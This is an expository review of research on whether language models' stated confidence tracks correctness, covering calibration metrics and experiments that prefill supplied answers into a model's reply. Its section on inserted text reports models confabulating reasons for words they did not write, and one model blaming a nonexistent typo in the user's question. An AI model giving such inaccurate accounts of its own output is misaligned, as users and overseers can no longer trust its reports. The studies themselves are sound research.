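# Does a language model's stated confidence track correctness? Tests with supplied answers

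## What stated confidence is, and why a model's own answers cannot test it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A user who asks it a question can also ask how likely its answer is to be correct, and the model will reply with, for example, "90%", "very high", or a grade from E to A. This reply is the model's stated confidence, which researchers mostly call "verbalized confidence". People want it because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and a trustworthy stated confidence would let users skip doubtful answers or pass them to an expert.

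Researchers usually test a model's stated confidence with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. They have the model answer the questions, collect a confidence for each answer, and check whether high confidence goes with correct answers. Some models have done well on this test. But a model can do well even if its confidence depends only on the question, so that it would give the same number to a right answer and a wrong one.

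### Ways of asking

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question, as a percentage or as one of five words. They believed it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

Later chat models needed no such training, because they give a number when a user asks for one. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared two ways to ask. The model either gave its answer and a probability in one reply, or gave only its answer first and then a probability when asked in a second round of dialogue. They also asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and for phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which they converted to numbers using a survey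 of 123 people.

Researchers choose the scale for stated confidence, and their choices vary. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, used five scales: letters from E to A, digits from 0 to 9, the words low, medium and high, decimals from 0 to 1, and percentages. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used seven verbal grades and converted them to evenly spaced numbers, with "very low" as 0, "medium" as 0.5 and "very high" as 1.

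In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) instead showed the model a question and a "proposed answer", asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to (A) as its next token. This probability is called P(True). The model doesn't state its confidence as a number, so the experimenter needs access to its probabilities or a way to estimate them. Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) by sampling the reply repeatedly, because the commercial models they used did not expose their probabilities.

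Token confidence also comes from the model's probabilities, but here nobody asks the model to judge anything. The experimenter takes the tokens of the answer itself and computes how probable the model found them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long:

c_token = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

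where p_k is the probability of the answer's k-th token given all the text before it. The score belongs to a string of words, and that causes trouble. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" make the same claim, and the model has to divide its probability between them and every other phrasing. Lin and colleagues gave this as their reason for wanting confidence in words: token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of putting a claim, while a person who says "probably" is talking about the claim.

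Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded them. Average token confidence was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence looked better calibrated. Some of the disagreement in the literature over which score to prefer may come only from such differences in the preceding text.

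A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single string of tokens. A chat template adds markers that divide the string into a user's turn, which holds what the person wrote, and an assistant's turn, which holds what the model wrote. The model continues the string from the marker that opens its own turn. An experimenter can write the first words of that turn and let the model continue from there. This text is called a prefill, and it can contain an answer that the model never gave. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish its own earlier samples from tokens that came from someone else.

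### Calibration and discrimination

A set of confidences can be good in two senses. It is calibrated if the confidences match how often the answers are correct so, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Formally, Pr(correct | c = p) = p for every value p. The set discriminates if correct answers receive higher confidences than wrong ones, even if the confidences are not calibrated.

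Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the first. The researcher sorts the n answers into bins by confidence (ten bins, as a rule) and compares accuracy with average confidence inside each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Tian and colleagues point out that a system can get a perfect ECE of zero by guessing at random between two options and saying 50% each time.

The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

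Brier = (1/n) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of .25. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability, so the score rewards both calibration and discrimination but combines them in one number.

For discrimination alone the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, with confidences c⁺ and c⁻:

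AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

Chance is .5 and perfect ranking is 1. Only the order counts, so dividing every confidence by ten would leave AUROC untouched and ruin the ECE. (The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is a different quantity. It tracks accuracy as a system answers a growing share of the questions, most confident first.)

### What researchers found on models' own answers

The early results were encouraging, but their limitations look more serious now than they did then. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number. The mean squared error of its stated confidence was 22.0 on a scale of 100, against 34.1 for a constant guess and 37.4 for token confidence. On multiplication and division, its error was about the same as the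 constant guess's, at 15.5 against 15.3. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, whether or not the answer itself was correct, so the model learned to report how hard a type of question was for it. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that a correct "10 × 10 = 100" might carry a low-confidence label because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated P(True) values when they showed it either the correct option or a randomly chosen wrong option from a multiple-choice test, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The task was harder with the model's own answers. P(True) stayed around 50% without worked examples in the prompt, and adding a few improved its calibration. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong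 ones when smaller models had written them. The researchers suggested that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

For the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of .140 when they estimated the probability of an answer by sampling, and .068 when the model stated a probability in the same reply as its answer. When the model stated the probability in a later turn, the ECE was .131, nearly as high as with sampling. Asking for two guesses lowered it to .050 in one reply and .047 in a later turn. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the one-reply ECE was .389, so the good calibration on TriviaQA did not carry over.

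Xiong, Hu and colleagues were less positive about the approach in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite it for the finding that stated confidence tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty. Kim and Kang cite it for the finding that agreement among several sampled answers is a better guide than the stated number.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extended these tests to newer kinds of model and still found overconfidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, among them DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and a larger reasoning budget raised their confidence in wrong answers further. Having a model look for flaws in its first chain of reasoning helped o3-mini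 and R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse. All four models date from December 2024 to February 2025, so the figures describe that generation. To look for the cause of overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, that training added an average of 13.1 percentage points to the ECE of token confidence, and the chat template added another 2.7.

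The other change is that several recent papers test whether stated confidence responds to the answer at all, instead of measuring how well it matches accuracy across many questions.

### A good score that ignores the answer

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right. It states a confidence of .9 for any answer to an easy question and .3 for any answer to a hard one.

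Its ECE is zero because 90% of the answers at .9 are right and 30% of the answers at .3 are right. AUROC compares each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them (90 × 70), the right answer belongs to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 3,000, both answers come from the same group and tie. In the remaining 300, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Ties count half, so AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or about .81. Stated confidence in Kim and Kang's real models had an average AUROC of .702.

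This model always gives the same number to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, even though its result is excellent by the usual standards. AUROC cannot detect this failure because each question contributes only one answer, so every right-wrong pair in the calculation comes from two different questions.

A second rater, by contrast, assesses the answer without information about the question's difficulty. It is not very good, giving .8 to three quarters of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, and .3 to the rest.

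| Rater | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Average margin, right minus wrong answer to one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the difficulty | 0 | .15 | .81 | 0 |
| Looks only at the answer | .025 | .18 | .75 | .25 |
| Says .6 to everything | 0 | .24 | .50 | 0 |

The first rater does at least as well as the second on all three standard measures, but only the second would help someone choose between two candidate answers to the same question.

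*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation that makes the same point. Each of 100,000 questions had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ten answers, each correct with probability 1 − d. A score of 1 − d, which contains no information about the individual answer, had an ECE of .01, a Brier score of .17 and an AUROC of .83. (Integration gives 1/6 and 5/6 for the last two.) The AUROC does include comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question, but these are such a tiny share of all the pairs that they barely affect it.

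An invented rater shows only that the scores permit this failure, but there are signs that real confidences come close to it. Xia and colleagues defined sensitivity as the extent to which confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between rewordings of one answer, and measured it for five confidence methods on nine models. One method, which rescales token confidence with two fitted constants, ranked in the top two on both Brier score and AUROC. Yet its sensitivity, like that of stated confidence, was lower than that of random numbers, while P(True) and plain token confidence did better than random. Sensitivity is a crude measure because it ignores correctness, and two different wrong answers may well deserve the same low confidence. Still, Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern with another method. They sampled up to 30 of the model's own answers to each question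 and found that the probabilities it assigned to the possible confidence grades hardly changed from one answer to the next.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models state a percentage for each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in turn. A model that wrote 100% every time would have an ECE of .75, because only one option in four is correct. The chat version of Qwen3 30B had an ECE of .68.

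Difficulty is still a useful signal. If a system only has to choose between showing its own answer and passing the question to a person, an accurate report that it usually fails on similar questions helps a good deal. Seo and colleagues, following earlier work, would call that report uncertainty, a property of the question alone, and keep the word confidence for a judgement about a question together with an answer. The distinction matters when the answer comes from elsewhere, because the invented model will output .9 even if a user pastes in a wrong answer to an easy question.

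### What else confidence could follow

The most obvious alternative is that stated confidence tracks how hard a question is rather than whether the answer is correct, and researchers worried about this from the start. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question before seeing any answer, and they warned in a footnote that it might be learning how hard the question was in general.

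A model's stated confidence could also reflect how plausible an answer is rather than whether it is correct. Asked for the third president of the United States, a model could give a low number to "Paris" and a high one to the wrong answer "John Adams" merely because Adams was a president. Rejecting Paris shows that the model knows what kind of answer the question calls for. Rejecting Adams takes more knowledge, and a randomly chosen wrong option does not always test that knowledge.

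Kim and Kang found that stated confidence depends on how a correct answer is written. A model might, for instance, rate "Thomas Jefferson", the form most texts use, above a rarer spelling of the same name.

Stated confidence may also track the model's own belief. Suppose a model would answer that Adams was the third president. It may give Adams a high number and Jefferson, the correct answer, a low one. Those numbers would reflect its belief accurately, but they would measure agreement with its own answer rather than correctness. On questions the model mostly gets right, agreement and correctness nearly coincide, so more data from such questions will not show which one its confidence tracks.

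Authorship of an answer is different from belief in it. A model might favour an answer because it appears in the assistant's turn, where the model's own words normally appear, even if the model would have answered otherwise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report such an effect and call it ownership bias.

When a model rates only what it has just written, the last four of these barely vary, because the answer is nearly always one that the model finds plausible, in the wording it prefers, consistent with its belief and in its own turn. Difficulty does vary from question to question, and it can produce good scores on its own. To separate the candidates, an experimenter has to keep the question fixed and change the answer.

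## What placing an answer in the model's reply does to its confidence

Kim and Kang kept the question fixed and changed the answer. Their confidence prompt asks a model for a short guess and the probability that the guess is correct. They also had the model rate two answers that they supplied themselves. One was the benchmark's main correct answer. The other was another model's wrong answer to the question or, if no other model had given a different wrong answer, an off-type answer, meaning the correct answer to a different question. To measure the model's confidence in a supplied answer, they start its reply with "Guess:", that answer and "Probability:". The model then generates only the number. When it rates its own answer, it generates the answer first, then the number. If its own answer gets the higher number, the model may be more confident in that answer, or the supplied answer may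 have received a lower number only because it was inserted.

### Inserting the model's own answer

Kim and Kang tested whether inserting an answer into a model's reply is enough to change its stated confidence. They took the answer the model had generated, inserted it in the same way as any other supplied answer, and had the model state its confidence again. Mean confidence moved by at most .022 in any of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and on average 96.9% of the individual values stayed exactly the same.

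Most of that agreement is expected. The model sees only the text, not who wrote it, and the experimenters used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the inserted text matches the original token for token, the model has to give the same number, apart from small numerical errors in the computation. The values that changed probably did so because the text differed slightly. Kim and Kang don't identify the cause, but Llama-3-8B sometimes left out the labels in its original replies and Ministral-3-8B often put the probability in bold, while the inserted text always used the standard format.

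So the control shows that placing an answer in the model's reply has little effect by itself on the model's stated confidence. Because the control uses the model's own answer, it can't show how a model reacts to text it would not have written.

In another check, Kim and Kang also collected each model's answers to a prompt that asked only for a short guess. These differed from its answers to the confidence prompt on 59.5% of the questions. When they inserted the short-guess answers into the confidence prompt, stated confidence had an AUROC of .708, compared with .702 for answers the models generated in response to that prompt. Inserting answers did not make stated confidence worse at ranking answers, although AUROC would not detect a uniform drop in confidence.

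### What .022 means for small differences

Kim and Kang's margins, the differences in stated confidence between two answers to the same question, are small too. The model gives the canonical reference (the benchmark's main correct answer) .056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The control matters little here because both answers are inserted, so any effect that insertion has equally on both cancels out.

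The effect of insertion matters more when one of the answers is the model's own. On questions that the models got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer .044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, averaged over all 20 settings. The largest shift from insertion in any one setting was .022, half of that margin. About 600 of the 19,604 confidence values changed in the control. It is hard to believe that insertion explains the whole margin, because nearly all of those changes would have to be among the 9,359 questions in the comparison, and each value would have to fall by about .7.

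Smaller differences are less trustworthy. The models gave their own wrong answers .008 more confidence than the canonical reference, and the 95% interval for this difference excludes zero. But the interval covers only chance variation in which questions were sampled, and does not account for any slight, systematic effect of insertion. The same caution applies to a difference of .02 or .03 in a single setting. A simple remedy would be to use the re-inserted value for the model's own answer too, so that both answers go through the same procedure.

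### Token confidence depends on the preceding text

Token confidence is much more sensitive to its surroundings, as its rise from .149 after a bare question to .732 in the original prompt showed. To see which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang built it up in steps and put either "Answer:" or "Guess:" before the answer:

| Text in the user's turn | Mean token confidence after "Answer:" | After "Guess:" |
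|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .185 | .229 |
| Question with a request for a short guess only | .562 | .582 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | .608 | .663 |
| Full confidence prompt | .612 | .732 |

Most of the rise comes from asking for a short guess. One possible explanation is that, without this request, a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence, so a reply that starts with just the name is unlikely even when the model is confident in the name.

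An answer also scores higher in the prompt that produced it. After a bare question, answers from the confidence prompt and the short-guess prompt had nearly the same token confidence, .149 and .157 respectively. In the confidence prompt, the answers generated there scored .187 higher than the short-guess answers. On questions where the two answers differed, they scored .318 higher, but they scored .121 lower when Kim and Kang scored both under the short-guess instruction. Greedy decoding explains this because it picks the tokens that are most probable in the prompt it is answering.

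Token confidence drops most for the reference answer. In the confidence prompt, scoring it in place of the model's own answer lowered mean token confidence by .458, to .273. After a bare question, the drop was only .048. Some of the larger drop could reflect the model's errors, since a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer will assign low probability to the right one. But even when the model's answer was correct, the reference averaged .460, compared with .833 for the model's own answer. Two correct answers can be worded differently.

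Token confidence is therefore a poor measure for comparing a model's own answers with supplied ones. It gives the model's own answers an advantage roughly ten times the .044 margin found in stated confidence. Kim and Kang warn that a threshold set on a model's own answers will not carry over to answers from elsewhere.

### Does the model treat inserted text as its own?

Stated confidence might still depend on whether the model wrote the answer itself, in ways that the control can't detect. A model might treat any answer in its reply as its own, which would raise its confidence in wrong answers and shrink the gap in confidence between right and wrong ones. Or it might state lower confidence in an answer unlike what it would have written, even if the answer is correct.

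Some evidence suggests that models stand by answers that appear to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when shown that answer. The tendency was much smaller when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model of similar size. Kim and Kang don't tell the model that the supplied answer came from elsewhere, and the chat template marks it as part of the model's own reply.

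A model may even take responsibility for nonsense inserted into its answer. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaces every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model is still writing. In one example, "rowboat" appeared in Qwen2.5-72B's answer about the days of the week, and the model apologised for its mistake. In another, "doormat" appeared in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B's answer about the alphabet, and the model blamed a typo in the user's question. Neither model suggested that someone had altered its words, but these are single examples and don't show how often models respond this way.

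Seeing its own reasoning can help a model resist a false account of what it said. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had fifteen models make a choice and then calmly told them they had chosen the opposite, with the original reply still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of trials when its first reply included reasoning, and in 51.7% when it contained only the choice. Removing the reasoning significantly increased acceptance in four of the fifteen models and reduced it in one, while six caught almost every false claim either way. A supplied answer of a few words also lacks reasoning, so a model has little to check it against except what it would have said.

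Any tendency for models to favor an answer because it appears in their own reply has limits. Kim and Kang's models gave off-type answers, which belong to a different question, an average stated confidence of only .183, even though these answers appeared in the same place in the reply as the others.

### Do models notice inserted text?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own words from inserted ones. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

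Lindsey then tested 50 sentence-word pairs, adding an activation pattern for the inserted word to the model's internal activity as it read the sentence. The models disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. The pattern had to match the word, and adding it after the reply did not work. The models therefore seem to use a trace of what they were about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable.

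G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, made a similar comparison in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, for example, and started its reply with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. In five of eight subject areas, it reliably reported prefills of 4 to 15 tokens, with probabilities from .56 to .99. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that asked about haggis directly. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below .01 in four of the five areas and to .16 in the other.

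Models also react to text they didn't write, even when they aren't asked about it. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations seem possible and low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Entropy was lower when a model read its own text than when it read another model's. The difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between .1 and .4 nats (a unit of entropy) in those with about 70 billion. The models in Kim and Kang's test have 7 to 9 billion parameters, much closer to the small end of this range, so they may react only weakly, and the same test on larger models could give different results.

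Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, reported in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They started with 1,527 questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model afterwards whether all of its earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text went, and never flagged its own text. Its accuracy was therefore 55% to 68% when altered and unaltered text are weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

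Models often flagged inserted text but still went along with it, or departed from it without flagging it. The closest match to a supplied answer is the condition in which Wang and colleagues wrote roughly the first 25 words of the model's reply. In that condition, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of cases, and in 12% it returned to its own preference without flagging anything. The second pattern is more worrying for a confidence test, because a model asked only for a number has no chance to say that the answer looks foreign but could still give a lower number.

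Style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while disagreement with the content mainly affected whether the model went back to its own view. Opus 4.5 also identified some text by its formatting, citing hidden tags that the evaluation software had added to another model's messages. Kim and Kang's data contain a milder formatting cue, as 342 of the 3,837 answers from Ministral-3-8B still have the asterisks it uses for bold type. Otherwise, an answer of two or three words has little style to recognise.

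None of these studies of inserted text measured stated confidence in a factual answer, and Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded factual questions. On a factual question, what the model was about to say is its own best answer, so a signal that the inserted text differs from it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement. The cleanest comparison therefore uses two answers that the model would not have given. On the questions that Kim and Kang's models got wrong, the models would have given neither the canonical reference nor another model's wrong answer, and their confidence in the reference was .036 higher.

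## Correct answers against plausible wrong answers

The .036 margin covers only questions that the models got wrong. Over all 12,540 pairs of a canonical reference and another model's wrong answer, Kim and Kang found an average margin of .056, with a 95% interval from .050 to .062. The models favour the right answer, but only slightly and not reliably. They gave it higher confidence in 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46%, and lower confidence in 22%.

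A user who picks the answer with the higher stated confidence, tossing a coin when they tie, will be right about 55% of the time (32% plus half of 46%). This figure is the within-question AUROC, which *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) defines as the AUROC for each question separately, averaged over questions. The same models' stated confidence had an AUROC of .702 on their own answers, where every comparison was between different questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the answers and the mix of questions differ, but we would expect a gap this size if the .702 was due in large part to differences in question difficulty.

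Some uses of confidence depend entirely on differences between answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that has a model answer a question several times and uses the confidence in each answer to help choose among them. A score that changes only with the question can't help with that choice. In those experiments, the larger the gap between two answers' confidences, the more often the higher-rated answer was correct. In Kim and Kang's data, nearly half of the gaps are zero.

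| Pairs (canonical reference against plausible wrong answer) | Number | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12,540 | .056 | .050 to .062 |
| Wrong answer also listed as wrong by the benchmark | 412 | .083 | .045 to .121 |
| Questions the model got wrong | 9,359 | .036 | .029 to .042 |
| Remaining pairs, mostly questions it got right | 3,181 | about .11 to .12 (calculated) | none |

The margin was .074 on both TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ, .076 on TruthfulQA, and only .022 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Kim and Kang don't explain the low MMLU figure. It may be low because they asked MMLU's multiple-choice questions without the choices. A question that begins "Which of the following" has many good answers when no list follows, and another model's "wrong" answer may be one of them.

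That problem could affect the other datasets too, because Kim and Kang grade answers by matching strings. An answer counts as correct if it equals one of the benchmark's accepted answers, or if one string contains the other, so a correct answer in words that the benchmark doesn't list counts as wrong. They flagged wrong answers that differed from the reference only in details such as accents and plural endings, read them by hand, and removed 69 pairs whose "wrong" answer was correct. This check doesn't catch synonyms.

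The 412 pairs in the table are a stricter check, because SciQ, TruthfulQA or MMLU lists the other model's answer as a wrong option, so calling it wrong doesn't depend on string matching. The margin for these pairs is .083, which is still a small difference between a right answer and a wrong one. It is larger than .056, as one would expect if some of the other pairs were mislabelled, but its interval includes .056. If mislabelled pairs had a margin of zero and all others .083, a third of the pairs would have to be mislabelled to account for the whole difference.

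### Ignorance or insensitivity?

A small margin isn't a fault when the model can't answer the question. Someone who doesn't know who the third president was has no reason to rate Jefferson above Adams. Most of the pairs come from questions the model can't answer, because the plausible wrong answers are other models' mistakes, and models tend to fail on the same questions. Kim and Kang's models had an accuracy of .236 on the questions with a plausible wrong answer and .765 on the rest.

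The more telling margin is the one on questions the model got right. Kim and Kang don't report it, but their other figures allow an estimate. Subtracting the 9,359 pairs from the full set leaves 3,181, with an average margin of

(12,540 × .056 − 9,359 × .036) / 3,181 ≈ .115

Because both margins are rounded, the true value could be between .111 and .118. About 220 of these pairs also seem to come from questions the model got wrong, since an accuracy of .236 implies only about 2,960 correct answers. If those pairs had a margin of .036, the value for correct answers alone would be about .12. The estimate is therefore .11 to .12, but it was calculated from rounded figures rather than measured directly, so it has no confidence interval.

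The margin is about three times as wide when the model could answer the question itself, so the overall margin is small partly because the model doesn't know some of the answers. But .12 is still a small margin when the model has just shown it can answer correctly, and it may reflect whether the supplied answer matches the model's own rather than whether it is correct.

The models' correct answers may have been lucky. Greedy decoding returns the most probable answer even when the model gives it a probability of only 30%, and these are hard questions that at least one other model got wrong. A model that gives Jefferson a slightly higher probability than Adams will answer correctly, but nearly equal ratings for the two would still be justified.

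The models' lack of knowledge doesn't justify such high probabilities, though. Averaged over the 20 settings, the models gave the reference answer a probability of .821 and the plausible wrong answer .761. (The two averages cover different sets of questions, so their difference isn't exactly the margin.) The two answers can't both be right, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to about 1.58. If the stated probabilities reflected the lack of knowledge, both would be low. The models rated each answer without seeing the other, which may explain the inconsistency, but each probability is still too high for a model that gets fewer than a quarter of these questions right.

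A cleaner test would use questions that a model answers correctly in nearly all of many samples, and supply a plausible wrong answer to each. Kim and Kang's design leaves out most such questions, because it supplies an off-type answer when no other model has given a different wrong answer.

### The wording of a right answer

A model can also be less confident in a right answer because of how it is written. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang supplied two of them, the canonical reference and the first alias. If the reference were "Sunset Boulevard", for example, the alias might be "Sunset Blvd". Over 5,000 pairs, confidence was .114 higher for the canonical form than for the alias, with an interval from .105 to .123.

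In 1,245 of those pairs, the two forms were the same string apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing, and the difference was −.002. In the other 3,755, it was .152, about twice the TriviaQA margin between a right answer and a wrong one. Over all pairs, the difference ranged from .030 for Llama-3-8B to .225 for Qwen3.5-9B.

This effect is large enough to reverse the main result. When Kim and Kang used the first alias as the correct answer, the margin on TriviaQA fell from .074 to −.019 (interval −.036 to −.002), meaning that the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the right one. Someone who ran only this version would conclude that stated confidence on TriviaQA is unrelated to correctness, or even inversely related to it.

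The canonical form is closer to what the models write. When a model's own answer was correct, it matched the canonical form in 77% of cases and the alias in 18%. A model may therefore give lower confidence to a string it would be unlikely to write, regardless of the string's meaning. An exact match with the model's own wording doesn't seem to matter, because models gave about the same confidence to their own correct answers and to canonical answers written differently. Lower confidence may also be justified for some aliases, since an abbreviation or partial name can be ambiguous even if the benchmark accepts it.

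Wording also affects the .056. A model wrote the wrong answer in each pair, in the short, ordinary form that models use when asked for a guess, while the benchmark's compilers chose the form of the right answer. Any penalty for unusual wording therefore falls mostly on the right answer, so .056 may understate how much the models favour correct content. A fairer pair would take both answers from other models, one correct and one wrong. Wording can't be the only factor, however, because the margin was as large on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA, even though TruthfulQA's references are mostly full sentences that look nothing like a short guess.

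### Stability and sensitivity

Ideally, stated confidence would not change with wording alone, but would change with meaning. Xia and colleagues call these two properties stability and sensitivity, and measure them separately. The current version of their paper covers ten confidence methods and 11 models from five families, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 123 billion parameters.

They took 1,000 test questions from each of four benchmarks and sampled ten answers to each question. After each answer, they prompted the model again to ask how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of the groupings, and one approved 97.5% of them and the other 96.5%.

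Stability uses only the largest group, L. It is one minus the standard deviation of confidence within that group, averaged over the N questions:

stability = 1 − (1/N) × Σ_i SD(confidence in L_i)

Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest, S. Let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group A and an answer from group B. Then

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ_i |D(L_i, S_i) − D(L_i, L_i)|

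The second term removes differences caused by rewording alone. A score that depends only on the question has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

Stated confidence came close to that. Its stability was between .98 and 1.00 on the four benchmarks, and its sensitivity was .03 on SciQ, .05 on Natural Questions, .07 on PopQA and .08 on TriviaQA. Random numbers had a sensitivity of .18 in the simulation. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a sensitivity of .109 over all the benchmarks, somewhat better than the average model's, but P(True) from the same model reached .226. Among the open models, stated confidence wasn't consistently more sensitive in larger ones. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones could behave differently.

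The table compares four methods on SciQ, where the models were most accurate, and PopQA, where they were least accurate. The last row shows results for a small classifier that Xia and colleagues trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The classifier's input is the model's internal state at the end of the question, so it does not include the answer.

| Method | Sensitivity, SciQ / PopQA | AUROC, SciQ / PopQA | ECE, SciQ / PopQA |
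|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .03 / .07 | .64 / .66 | .15 / .61 |
| P(True) | .18 / .25 | .73 / .80 | .15 / .33 |
| Token confidence | .17 / .20 | .68 / .84 | .08 / .39 |
| Classifier that sees only the question | .00 / .00 | .68 / .82 | .06 / .08 |

The classifier has a sensitivity of zero by construction, yet it scores better than stated confidence on both AUROC and ECE. It had the advantage of being trained on which answers were correct, while stated confidence came straight from the model. Even so, it is a real example of the hypothetical rater who knew only how difficult each question was.

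Sensitivity doesn't measure correctness, so a model can score perfectly on it while stating more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It sometimes answered "Concave", which is right, and sometimes "Convex", which is wrong. It stated a confidence of 0 for both "Concave" and "Concave lens" and 1 for "Convex", yet its stability and sensitivity on this question were both 1.

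Xia and colleagues partly deal with this by separating questions where the two groups were both right or both wrong from questions where one was right and the other wrong. If confidence followed correctness, it should differ more in the second case. For P(True), sensitivity rose from .231 to .347. For stated confidence it went from .084 to .089. (Both of these exceed the benchmark averages, perhaps because those also include questions where all ten answers meant the same thing.)

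This comparison weakens the explanation that the models simply don't know which answer is right. P(True) comes from the same models and the same answers, so if its values differ more when correctness differs, the models have some information about which answer is right, and their stated confidence reflects hardly any of it. The evidence is indirect because sensitivity measures the size of a difference, not its direction. But P(True) also had the higher AUROC on all four benchmarks, which suggests that its larger differences mostly favor the correct answer.

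The two studies use different rewordings, which may explain why one finds near-perfect stability and the other finds a drop of .152 for aliases. Xia and colleagues compare wordings that the model itself produced, many of them probably identical or nearly so, while an alias may be a form that the model would hardly ever write. A score can also be stable because it barely changes at all. Across methods and models, more stable scores tended to be less sensitive (rank correlation −.80).

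### Is stated confidence independent of the answer?

Seo and colleagues go further and argue that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer, and that this is a primary cause of overconfidence. They compared the model's whole probability distribution over the grades, which can reveal changes that don't show up in the stated grade. A model may write "A" for two answers when "A" was almost certain for one and only slightly favored for the other. Kim and Kang's method would count that as a tie.

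To compare two such distributions, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ_c P(c) ln(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ × Σ_c Q(c) ln(Q(c) / M(c))

where c runs over the grades and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about .693, if they have no grade in common. Seo and colleagues computed it for every pair of answers to a question, using Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, MMLU and the logic questions of LogiQA. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

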